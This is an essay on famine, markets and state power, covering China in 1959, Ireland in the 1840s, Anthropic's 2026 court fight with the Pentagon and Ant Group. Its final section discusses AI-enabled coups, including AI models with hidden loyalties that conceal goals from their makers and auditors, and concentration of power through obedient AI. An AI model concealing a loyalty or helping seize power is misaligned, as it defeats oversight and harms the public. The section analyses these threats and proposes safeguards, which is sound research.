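With a free market in grain, Beijing would have learned of the shortage from prices, much as users of tin do in Hayek's example, because a steep rise in the price of rice in one province is hard to reconcile with a record harvest there. But the government had banned private trade and set the price itself, so it could learn nothing about the shortage from the price.

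Peasants also could not leave and take the news with them. At least a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, between October 1959 and April 1960, while its leaders tried to stop refugees from leaving. According to ChinaFile's *Who Killed More*, officials beat people to death for trying to reach the cities or on suspicion of hoarding grain.

The government controlled the newspapers, and the *People's Daily* published hundreds of articles about record harvests. The head of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial colleagues to publish whatever pleased their leaders and keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign and its false reports at a meeting of Party leaders. Mao had him purged, and other officials learned not to do the same.

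Fan and colleagues tried to infer who knew about the famine from who responded to it. Provincial officials decided how much grain to sell back to villages, while Beijing decided how much to move between provinces. By 1959 provincial officials were selling more grain back where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This suggests that provincial officials knew about the famine when Beijing did not, although leaders in Beijing who knew but did not care might have acted the same way. Fan and colleagues think that unlikely, because peasants were the Party's main supporters and Mao reversed his policies once he accepted that they were starving. Ó Gráda calls Mao's conduct reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance rather than deliberate starvation.

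A report on Xinyang reached Mao in October 1960. He trusted his informants so little that he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. His deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in his native province in 1961 and returned critical of the campaign. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961, and procurement fell.

Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about 10 million in 1960 to 2 million in 1961, even though villages kept less grain on average in 1961 than in either of the previous two years. Many of the earlier deaths were therefore avoidable. The government had 16.5 million tonnes of grain in storage in 1960.

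### Amartya Sen on famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He credited a free press, which tells the government that people are starving, and elections, which give it a reason to act. Preventing a famine is usually cheap, because a famine seldom threatens more than a small part of the population, and a government can give those people food or pay them to do public works. India has had no great famine since it became an independent democracy. Its last was in Bengal in 1943, under British rule.

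China in 1959 fits the theory well, since it had neither a free press nor competitive elections. But one case cannot establish a universal rule, and the political scientist Olivier Rubin points to possible counterexamples in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died in food crises under elected governments. Defenders can reply that these crises were too small to count as famines, or that Malawi and Niger were not functioning democracies, but each such reply leaves the rule covering fewer cases. A weaker claim, that elections and a free press make large famines much less likely, is consistent with these examples.

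A country can also prevent famine without elections. China has had no famine since 1961, despite holding no competitive national elections. Its government cut procurement from nearly 30% of the harvest in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and the country later grew much richer.

Democracy also does less to prevent hunger that never becomes news. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's higher ordinary death rate led to more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had. Sudden starvation can cause a scandal that brings down a government, but newspapers seldom give the front page to a child who dies after years of poor food and dirty water.

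### Ireland, where the government held back

The Chinese famine is strong evidence for the view that governments are more dangerous than companies. No company without an army could have taken grain from half a billion people and stopped them from leaving. Meng and colleagues add that more than 60% of the roughly 70 million famine deaths of the twentieth century occurred in economies without markets, including the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s. China accounts for a large part of that share, so the figure adds little evidence beyond the Chinese case. But similar disasters in three centrally planned countries are hard to blame on one leader's mistakes.

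The Irish famine of the 1840s is a counterexample. Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and had private farms, free trade in food and a fairly free press. About three million of its 8.5 million people lived mainly on potatoes. A plant disease ruined much of the potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Labourers who had grown their own food now had to buy it, and most had almost no money.

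Farmers and merchants kept selling grain and cattle to Britain, where customers could pay. Keeping the grain in Ireland would not have replaced the lost potatoes, but it could have helped during the winter of 1846–47, before large imports of American maize arrived. Prices rose, as Hayek would expect, but high prices bring food only to people who can pay them, and the Irish poor had almost no weight in what the market maximised.

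The government in London knew people were starving, because newspapers reported it and Parliament debated it. In 1845–46 Robert Peel's government bought maize abroad and sold it cheaply. Lord John Russell's government, which followed, was reluctant to interfere with private trade and relied on public works that paid too little to live on. In the summer of 1847 it switched to soup kitchens, which at their peak fed about three million people a day. It closed them that autumn, left Irish taxpayers to fund relief, and denied it to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre of land.

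The Irish famine killed about a million people, roughly one in eight. The Chinese famine killed about one in twenty, if the total was 30 million. Ireland, a market economy under a reluctant government, therefore lost a larger share of its people than Mao's planned economy did, though the Irish famine began with a far worse crop failure. More than a million people left Ireland, which saved many of them, but the poorest could not afford the fare.

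The state used force in both countries. Chinese officials used it to take food from the people who grew it. In Ireland, soldiers and police guarded food bound for the ports and helped landlords evict tenants who could not pay their rent. Hale would have pointed out that this market, too, depended on the state's willingness to keep hungry people away from food that belonged to someone else.

Each government could also have changed course much sooner. To do so, Mao's government needed accurate reports, which it had made dangerous to give. Russell's government already had accurate reports and enough money for relief, and the soup kitchens proved that it could feed people on a huge scale. But few Irish people could vote, and Ireland elected only about a sixth of the House of Commons, so ministers could let Irish people starve without losing office. Ireland is therefore also a reason not to rely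 on the free press alone in Sen's theory.

In principle, a state can feed poor people when the market does not, as the British government did in Ireland for one summer. Irish labourers needed that help, but Chinese peasants would have been better off if their government had taken less grain. Nobody inside China could make the state stop taking it until its leaders changed their minds.

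## Anthropic against the Pentagon: a company and a state in dispute

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for two purposes. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Anthropic could challenge this in court, unlike the Chinese villagers in 1959, who had no court that could stop officials from taking their grain. Judges have struck down some of the government's measures and upheld others. The dispute is a test of how much power a rich company and a powerful state have over each other.

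### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War) cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

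The military's terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the written terms, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model already running on military systems.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in emails that he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A police officer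 may lawfully watch a street, for example, but an AI could watch every street at once and record everyone who passed. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not in good conscience agree.

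The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it had up to six months to stop. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

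On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and later that week the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, knew of no American company that had received such a designation before. Negotiations were still under way when Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were very close to a deal.

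The Treasury, NASA and many other agencies stopped using Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, and they had opposite results. It had to file two because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

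| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2018 |
| Who has to pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Early decision | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September) |
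| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |

In August Lin ruled that the government had broken the law in several ways. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit this description. Nothing in the law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated matters. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers had already retreated from that ban by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting.

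Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. In the four-page memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign that anyone in the government had considered the company a supply-chain risk before the argument became public. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and officials had praised Claude throughout.

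The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the measures came only after he rejected the contract. This is a reasonable point about timing, but the government's lawyers weakened it by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If that was the worry, signing the contract would not have removed it.

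The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials were talking with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new model Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. The National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

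### The ruling in Washington

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Outsiders who filed arguments supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The only outsider who filed in support of the government was a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

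The judges disagreed mainly about the definition of a supply-chain risk. The 2018 law defines it as the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this describes people with bad intentions. The judges in the majority disagreed, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. They took "manipulate" to mean only arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that controls what its product will do, and so prevents some uses of it, can be a risk however good its reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant.

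The majority's definitions are very broad. Manufacturers program many drones not to fly near airports, and under these definitions a manufacturer that does this openly is manipulating its product to deny a function. Congress may not have meant to treat such a company like a foreign spy, though a court could still require the Pentagon to show that the risk in a particular case was significant.

Anthropic pointed out that it had no hidden switch for turning off Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI would be totally different three months later, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*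 (2026) reported.

The majority also relied on an incident that had worried Michael, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports connected the conversation with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the conversation raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and in the California case nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to the operation.

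The majority's worry about training has some merit, but it explains why the Pentagon should test new models carefully better than it explains why one company's products were uniquely dangerous. A company with strong moral objections to a use has a motive to train its next model to refuse it, and tests before deployment might not reveal every refusal. Every supplier trains its models, though, and the Pentagon cannot fully inspect any of them. A supplier that writes its objections into a contract has at least told the military which refusals to test for.

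The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's campaigning, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. The judges also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June, so an earlier hearing would probably have made no difference.

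Henderson thought that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant manipulation that was subversive and deceptive. But Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced it would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority. George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

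The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law. The courts looked at the same events but disagreed about whether the government was motivated by anger at what Anthropic said or at what it would not sign. Both could have played a part, since Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology but also repeated his demand for unrestricted access.

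### The appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon requests, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated which threats it had in mind.

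The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed it as open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because that court had overturned decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and they do not show how often the court turned down requests for rehearing. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's ruling too, so neither result is final.

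### Who should set the terms

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argues that a state will not let a private firm set the terms for a decisive technology. This is mainly a claim about how states behave, and Anthropic's own warnings make it more plausible. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on the danger of AI-enabled totalitarianism, and a company that describes its product this way can hardly expect a government to treat it as ordinary software.

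The events of 2026 only partly fit Thompson's view. Hegseth treated the refusal as a challenge to the state and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. But he also told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, so Claude was not yet decisive. A harder test would come if one company had a model that no competitor could match. The state also did not act as one. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other agencies were adopting Mythos and a federal judge was blocking the president's order.

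The economics blogger Noah Smith stresses the state's monopoly on force, which Weber used to define the state. If AI becomes a weapon, a company that decides how soldiers may use it shares a power that belongs to the government. For example, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin regarded this as an offer to be flexible, but an officer with minutes to respond to an attack might disagree.

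However, refusing to supply a weapon differs from using one. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after thousands of its employees protested. The government found other suppliers and did not declare Google a danger to the nation. Anthropic's position was somewhat more awkward for the military, because the company wanted to keep supplying Claude while limiting its use. The state's monopoly on force gives the Pentagon a good reason to refuse a product with conditions attached, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could refuse, but the monopoly does not require every company to sell the government whatever it wants.

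Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the government's only outside supporter in Washington, comes close to conceding this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier on which a military mission depends reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That objection supports choosing a different supplier, but it does not support banning the original supplier's dealings with everyone else.

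Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, defends private property and contract. On this view, Anthropic owns Claude and may offer it on whatever terms it likes, and the government may accept or refuse. Ball joined several think tanks and writers in a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) argued in another brief that the measures threaten the free market because they attach conditions to a company's business outside its government contracts.

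This position distinguishes refusing a deal from punishing someone else for refusing one, which is the distinction that matters most for coercive power. But if property and contract decide what the military may do with AI, the limits on surveillance depend on which company happens to win the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, a supplier's scruples protect the public only if its competitors share them, because otherwise they are in a competition trap where the more accommodating company gets the business.

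The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders trust neither side to serve the public. Amodei is unelected, and even people who buy Anthropic's shares get almost no vote on how he runs the company. Americans did elect Trump, but under "all lawful uses" officials judge what is lawful, often in secret. Nobody in the negotiations represented the people an AI might watch.

Congress could have made much of the dispute unnecessary. If a law had banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, "all lawful uses" would not have included it, and the ban would have bound OpenAI as well as Anthropic. But legislation is slow, and a company that already thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose has to decide what to do in the meantime. Distrust of both sides is a good reason to want a law, but it does not settle what Anthropic should have signed in February 2026.

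### What each side could do to the other

Nobody denied that the Pentagon, like any customer who dislikes a supplier's terms, could shop elsewhere. The table compares the government's measures and threats with what a very large private customer could do.

| Measure | Could a private customer do it? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude for the military | Yes | In force |
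| Keep Claude out of contractors' work for the military | Yes, as a term of its contracts | In force |
| Order all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Only in companies it owns | Struck down |
| Forbid contractors any dealings with Anthropic | Seldom, and competition law might prevent it | Struck down |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | No | Threatened but not used |
| Bring criminal charges | No | Threatened but not used |

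The measures still in force are roughly those that a dominant customer could impose. A supermarket chain can tell its suppliers not to use a packaging firm, and that may be enough to ruin the firm. But it cannot officially declare the firm a threat to national security, a designation that may frighten away customers who have never dealt with the supermarket.

The state could threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than it controlled as a customer. By cancelling its agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon could withhold at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its revenue in 2026 alone by several billion dollars. Most of that loss would have come from decisions other people made under government pressure.

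Anthropic had far less to threaten the government with. It could refuse to sign, and it could argue its case in the press and in court, but it could not switch off the copies of Claude that the military already had. Its main leverage was that officials wanted its products. Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and interest in Mythos gave the White House a reason to keep talking.

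Anthropic won quick relief from the courts in only one of its two cases. Lin blocked the broadest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, before most customers had time to leave. In Washington, the judges refused to suspend the other designation because they were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, and they saw the financial loss to one company as limited by comparison. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude therefore passed in early September, three weeks before the court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

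Anthropic kept its two restrictions, its models and most of its customers. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. Investors paid this price while the designation was still in force, so they evidently thought the company could prosper without the Pentagon.

The share price does not show that the government's measures were harmless. Anthropic maintained in September that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the dispute, or if Lin had let the ban on contractors stand. A smaller company might not have survived a few weeks of the ban, so it would have had a strong reason to sign, and no judge would have heard its objections.

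### How Beijing stopped Ant Group

China's government dealt very differently with Ant Group, which runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. In 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, controlled the company. Ant planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November that year. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a record at the time, at a valuation of over $300 billion.

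On 24 October Ma told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops and that regulators were holding back innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned him to a meeting and published draft rules for online lenders. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had made the decision personally.

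The regulators had a serious argument. Ant arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people, but banks and other investors supplied about 98% of the money, so they would bear most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Under the draft rules, lenders like Ant would have to put up at least 30% themselves. A careful regulator in any country might have wanted something similar. But Chinese regulators had approved the listing less than two weeks earlier, when Ant's share of its loans was already publicly known. Lin inferred retaliation partly from how soon Amodei's company was punished after his public statement, and it is tempting to make the same inference about Ant.

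Ant never tested it in court. The company apologised to investors and promised to follow the regulators' instructions. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but the Communist Party controls the courts, and a judge who overruled Xi would have risked a great deal. Over the next three years Ant reorganised its business under the central bank's supervision, Ma gave up control, and regulators fined the company almost $1 billion. In 2023 Ant offered to buy back some of its shares at a valuation of about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020. Some of that fall reflects tighter rules and a general slump in Chinese technology shares.

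Ma and Amodei both criticised officials in public, and both governments had plausible reasons for concern as well as wounded pride. Ma's company, Ant, lost its listing within ten days and had not regained it three years later. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had a court order against the broadest measures within a month and listed in November. Independent courts account for much of the difference, but Ant also needed official permission to lend money and sell its shares, while Anthropic could sell Claude to most of its customers without it. The American courts are themselves part of the state and have no forces of their own to enforce their rulings. Lin's order protected Anthropic because the Trump administration, although it appealed, did not ask for an emergency suspension and left the order in force in the meantime.

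## AI and the seizure of power by company or government leaders

Leaders have always depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers to carry out their orders, and an illegal order fails if enough of them refuse. Courts also depend on officials to enforce their rulings. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end leaders' dependence on other people. If machines did those jobs and obeyed one person, a small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. This would be an extreme *concentration of power*, in which a few people can decide for everyone and nobody can remove or check them.

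### Why leaders need people who can refuse

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how so few people can carry out a coup. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it can come true, even if most soldiers preferred the old government.

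In a stable democracy the same reasoning protects the government, because every soldier expects the others to defend the constitution. Elected leaders who want more power usually act gradually, filling the courts with supporters and changing the law, as in Venezuela. They still need officials and police to go along with each step.

Rulers also need people after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. Soldiers have families and neighbours, and a country runs badly if nobody wants to cooperate. A ruler with enough capable machines could ignore such discontent and even replace the allies who helped in the coup.

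### How AI could remove that need

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable models.

Military robots that openly obey a head of state might look quite legitimate. An American president commands the armed forces, so he or she could argue that the robots should follow presidential orders. Forethought imagines a government that buys such robots in a hurry during an international crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. A human soldier can refuse an illegal order, but these robots might carry it out. The robots could be a small part of the army, since Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed if a tenth of the forces obeyed and the rest did nothing.

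An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. Researchers have built simple models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Hiding a loyalty in a widely used model would be much harder today, because many employees work on each model and outsiders test it. The risk grows if AI takes over the work of building AI, because fewer people would see what went into each new model and one disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to the next.

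A leader's opponents can normally use the same tools, so exclusive access to AI would give the leader an advantage. Forethought expects few organisations to keep up with the cost of leading models, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over $1 billion by early 2027. Companies also use new models internally for months before selling them. If AI made research much faster, a few months' head start could become a very large lead. Inside a company, executives might be the only people with full access once AI had replaced most of the researchers. They could use the AI to plan political strategy, find loopholes in the law or break into computer systems.

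All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when Forethought published its study, but the AI need not have goals of its own. A model that did exactly what a dictator wanted would be aligned with the dictator but badly misaligned with everyone else. Making AI obey its owner therefore addresses only part of the danger from AI, and it can increase the danger of leaders using AI to seize power.

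### A president and a company chief compared

A head of state and the head of a leading AI company would start with different advantages.

| | Head of state | Chief executive of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Directs much of the government, within limits set by law | Runs one company, under laws that others make and enforce |
| Armed forces | Commands them, but soldiers may refuse illegal orders | Has none |
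| Computing power | Must buy it, build it or take it over | Already controls large data centres |
| Control of models | Depends on suppliers unless the state develops its own | Can influence how staff train models and who may use them |
| Main obstacle | Courts, legislators and officials who resist openly | Keeping the plan secret from staff, auditors and the state |

Leaders of AI companies have access to considerable computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A company chief also has early access to new models by default, whereas a president would have to demand it.

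A company chief who trained an AI model to help them seize power would have to keep its loyalty secret. Davidson points out that someone might invent a better test five years later and find the evidence in a stored copy of the model. Armies also use hundreds of different systems from many contractors, so a loyalty hidden in a general-purpose model would somehow have to reach the software that controls weapons. A president could install obedient systems openly, giving a lawful reason for each.

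Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised another obstacle. An executive who builds an AI with a hidden loyalty has learned that AI can hide its aims, and should worry that this one is also hiding some from its maker. Davidson replied that the company might have private tests that the model had never learned to pass, or might already have judged the model safe enough to sell, in which case adding a loyalty need not make it seem much riskier. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the model faster than a cautious company would, which gives a worried executive a reason to stop. The argument would not deter someone who thought the risk was small.

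While AI is only moderately capable, a head of state seems a more immediate danger than a company executive, because a president already commands an army and needs it to become more obedient, while an executive would have to obtain one. That could change if one company moved so far ahead that nobody else could inspect its work. A president and an executive could also conspire, combining the president's army with the company's AI.

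Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He based it on two necessary steps, each about 40% likely, although these multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Among other safeguards, Forethought proposes that developers train AI models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security measures or plant a hidden loyalty in an AI. It also proposes that contracts with governments include similar limits, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a supplier may face serious consequences for insisting on them.

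Other safeguards make the rules harder to evade. Independent auditors should have access to a model's inner workings and training data so that they can check it for hidden loyalties. Security controls should apply to even the most senior executives, so that no one can change a model alone. Armies should buy AI from several unrelated developers, and no single person should command enough machines to stage a coup. Legislators and outside experts should know what the most capable models can do, including models that a company uses only internally.

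A rule to obey the law is least helpful when lawful authority is disputed, which is also when the rule matters most. If two people both claimed to have won an election, and different courts supported them, an army of robots trained to follow the law would still need a way to determine whose orders were lawful. Forethought suggests that weapons should refuse to fire on a country's own citizens, which would avoid some of these judgements, but that rule could have dangerous exceptions too.

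A leader who wants power may also dismantle the safeguards. Forethought answers that a leader could not remove some of them alone, because other powerful people would lose out and could resist. Many leaders might also seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Forethought adds that nobody knows who will be in a position to take over, so even powerful people have a reason to support limits now. This last argument is weakest for the people best placed to seize power, such as a president in office or the head of the leading company, because they may have a fairly good idea of who would benefit.

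### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it, if governments stopped needing them as workers and soldiers. Governments rely on people's taxes too, so a government that impoverishes its people loses revenue. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would have more reason to please those companies and less reason to educate everyone else or keep them healthy.

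Countries that depend on oil income provide some evidence. Political scientists call them rentier states because their governments are funded by a resource rather than by taxes on their people, and many of these governments are not very accountable to their citizens. Qatar gives its citizens generous benefits but little say in national politics, and most of its residents are foreign workers with far fewer rights. Norway, an encouraging exception, was a democracy long before it found oil, and it puts much of the income into a publicly owned fund. Its experience suggests that people can keep control of a government that needs their taxes less, if they have that control before the money arrives. But Norway has always needed its citizens to work and to defend the country.

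Kulveit and colleagues also warn that repairing one institution may put more strain on another. If people lose their wages, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax the owners of AI and share out the money. Everyone would then depend on the state's goodwill just as the state was losing its practical reasons to treat them well. The companies paying the tax would have more money to spend on influencing the state.

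According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios share the assumption that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable because workers who still have jobs could strike, voters could restrict automation, and unrest could frighten investors. The gradual route therefore depends on people losing their means of resistance before they are alarmed enough to use them.

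### Owners, voters and people with neither wages nor property

An internet forum post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that machines would not take control just because they did all the work. Their income would go to their human owners. AI that served its owners well could invest their money and warn them if they were about to lose control. The leaders of a few governments and companies would have such advisers and strong reasons to listen to them. The post considers it about ten times less likely that all humans will gradually lose power than that AI will lead to an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

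Competition is the main difficulty for this reply. Suppose one company lets its AI make every decision while a rival insists on human approval. If approval takes days and the market changes within minutes, the first company will win. Its shareholders have left the decisions to others, as people who own shares through a pension fund do, but they can still collect the profits and replace the AI. They lose power only if they can no longer take back control, or no longer understand when they should.

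The reply is much less comforting for people who own little. A hypothetical town has 99 cleaners, who each earn $30,000 a year and have $10,000 in savings, and one investor with $50 million. All of this wealth earns 5% a year, so each cleaner gets $500 from savings and the investor gets $2.5 million. Then AI takes over the cleaning and raises the return to 20%. The investor's income rises to $10 million a year, while each cleaner's falls from $30,500 to $2,000.

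A 30% tax on the investor's income would raise $3 million, enough to give every cleaner slightly more than the lost wage and still leave the investor far richer than before. But the cleaners need a way to make the investor pay. They used to be able to strike as well as vote, and now they can only vote. The vote's effect depends on tax officials collecting the money and the police enforcing the law. If the officials and police were machines that obeyed the investor, or worked for a government that the investor paid for, the cleaners could win every election and still not receive the money.

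Pensioners are evidence for the more hopeful view. Most neither work nor fight, yet many democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them. They vote in large numbers, and they have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. A population in which nobody worked would still have votes, but no working relatives to support its claims. The hopeful view is therefore plausible where elections already decide who controls the police and the army, and continue to do so as those forces automate. It gives little reassurance to people in countries without free elections, or to foreigners who lose their jobs to AI that another government taxes.

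The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so people could deal with it later, with the help of better AI. Waiting is reasonable for problems that become visible while most people still have influence. It is less reasonable for measures such as partial public ownership of AI, which are easier to obtain while workers still have something to bargain with.

### Why a ruler might leave people something

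Even a ruler nobody could remove might have selfish reasons to treat people tolerably. In a 1993 article, the economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything from a village and moves on. A bandit who settles and keeps other thieves away does better by taking a regular share, because villagers who lose their whole harvest will plant less next year. The settled bandit may also pay for things that make the village richer. Olson pointed to the Chinese warlord Feng Yuxiang, whom many of his subjects preferred to the roving bandits he had defeated.

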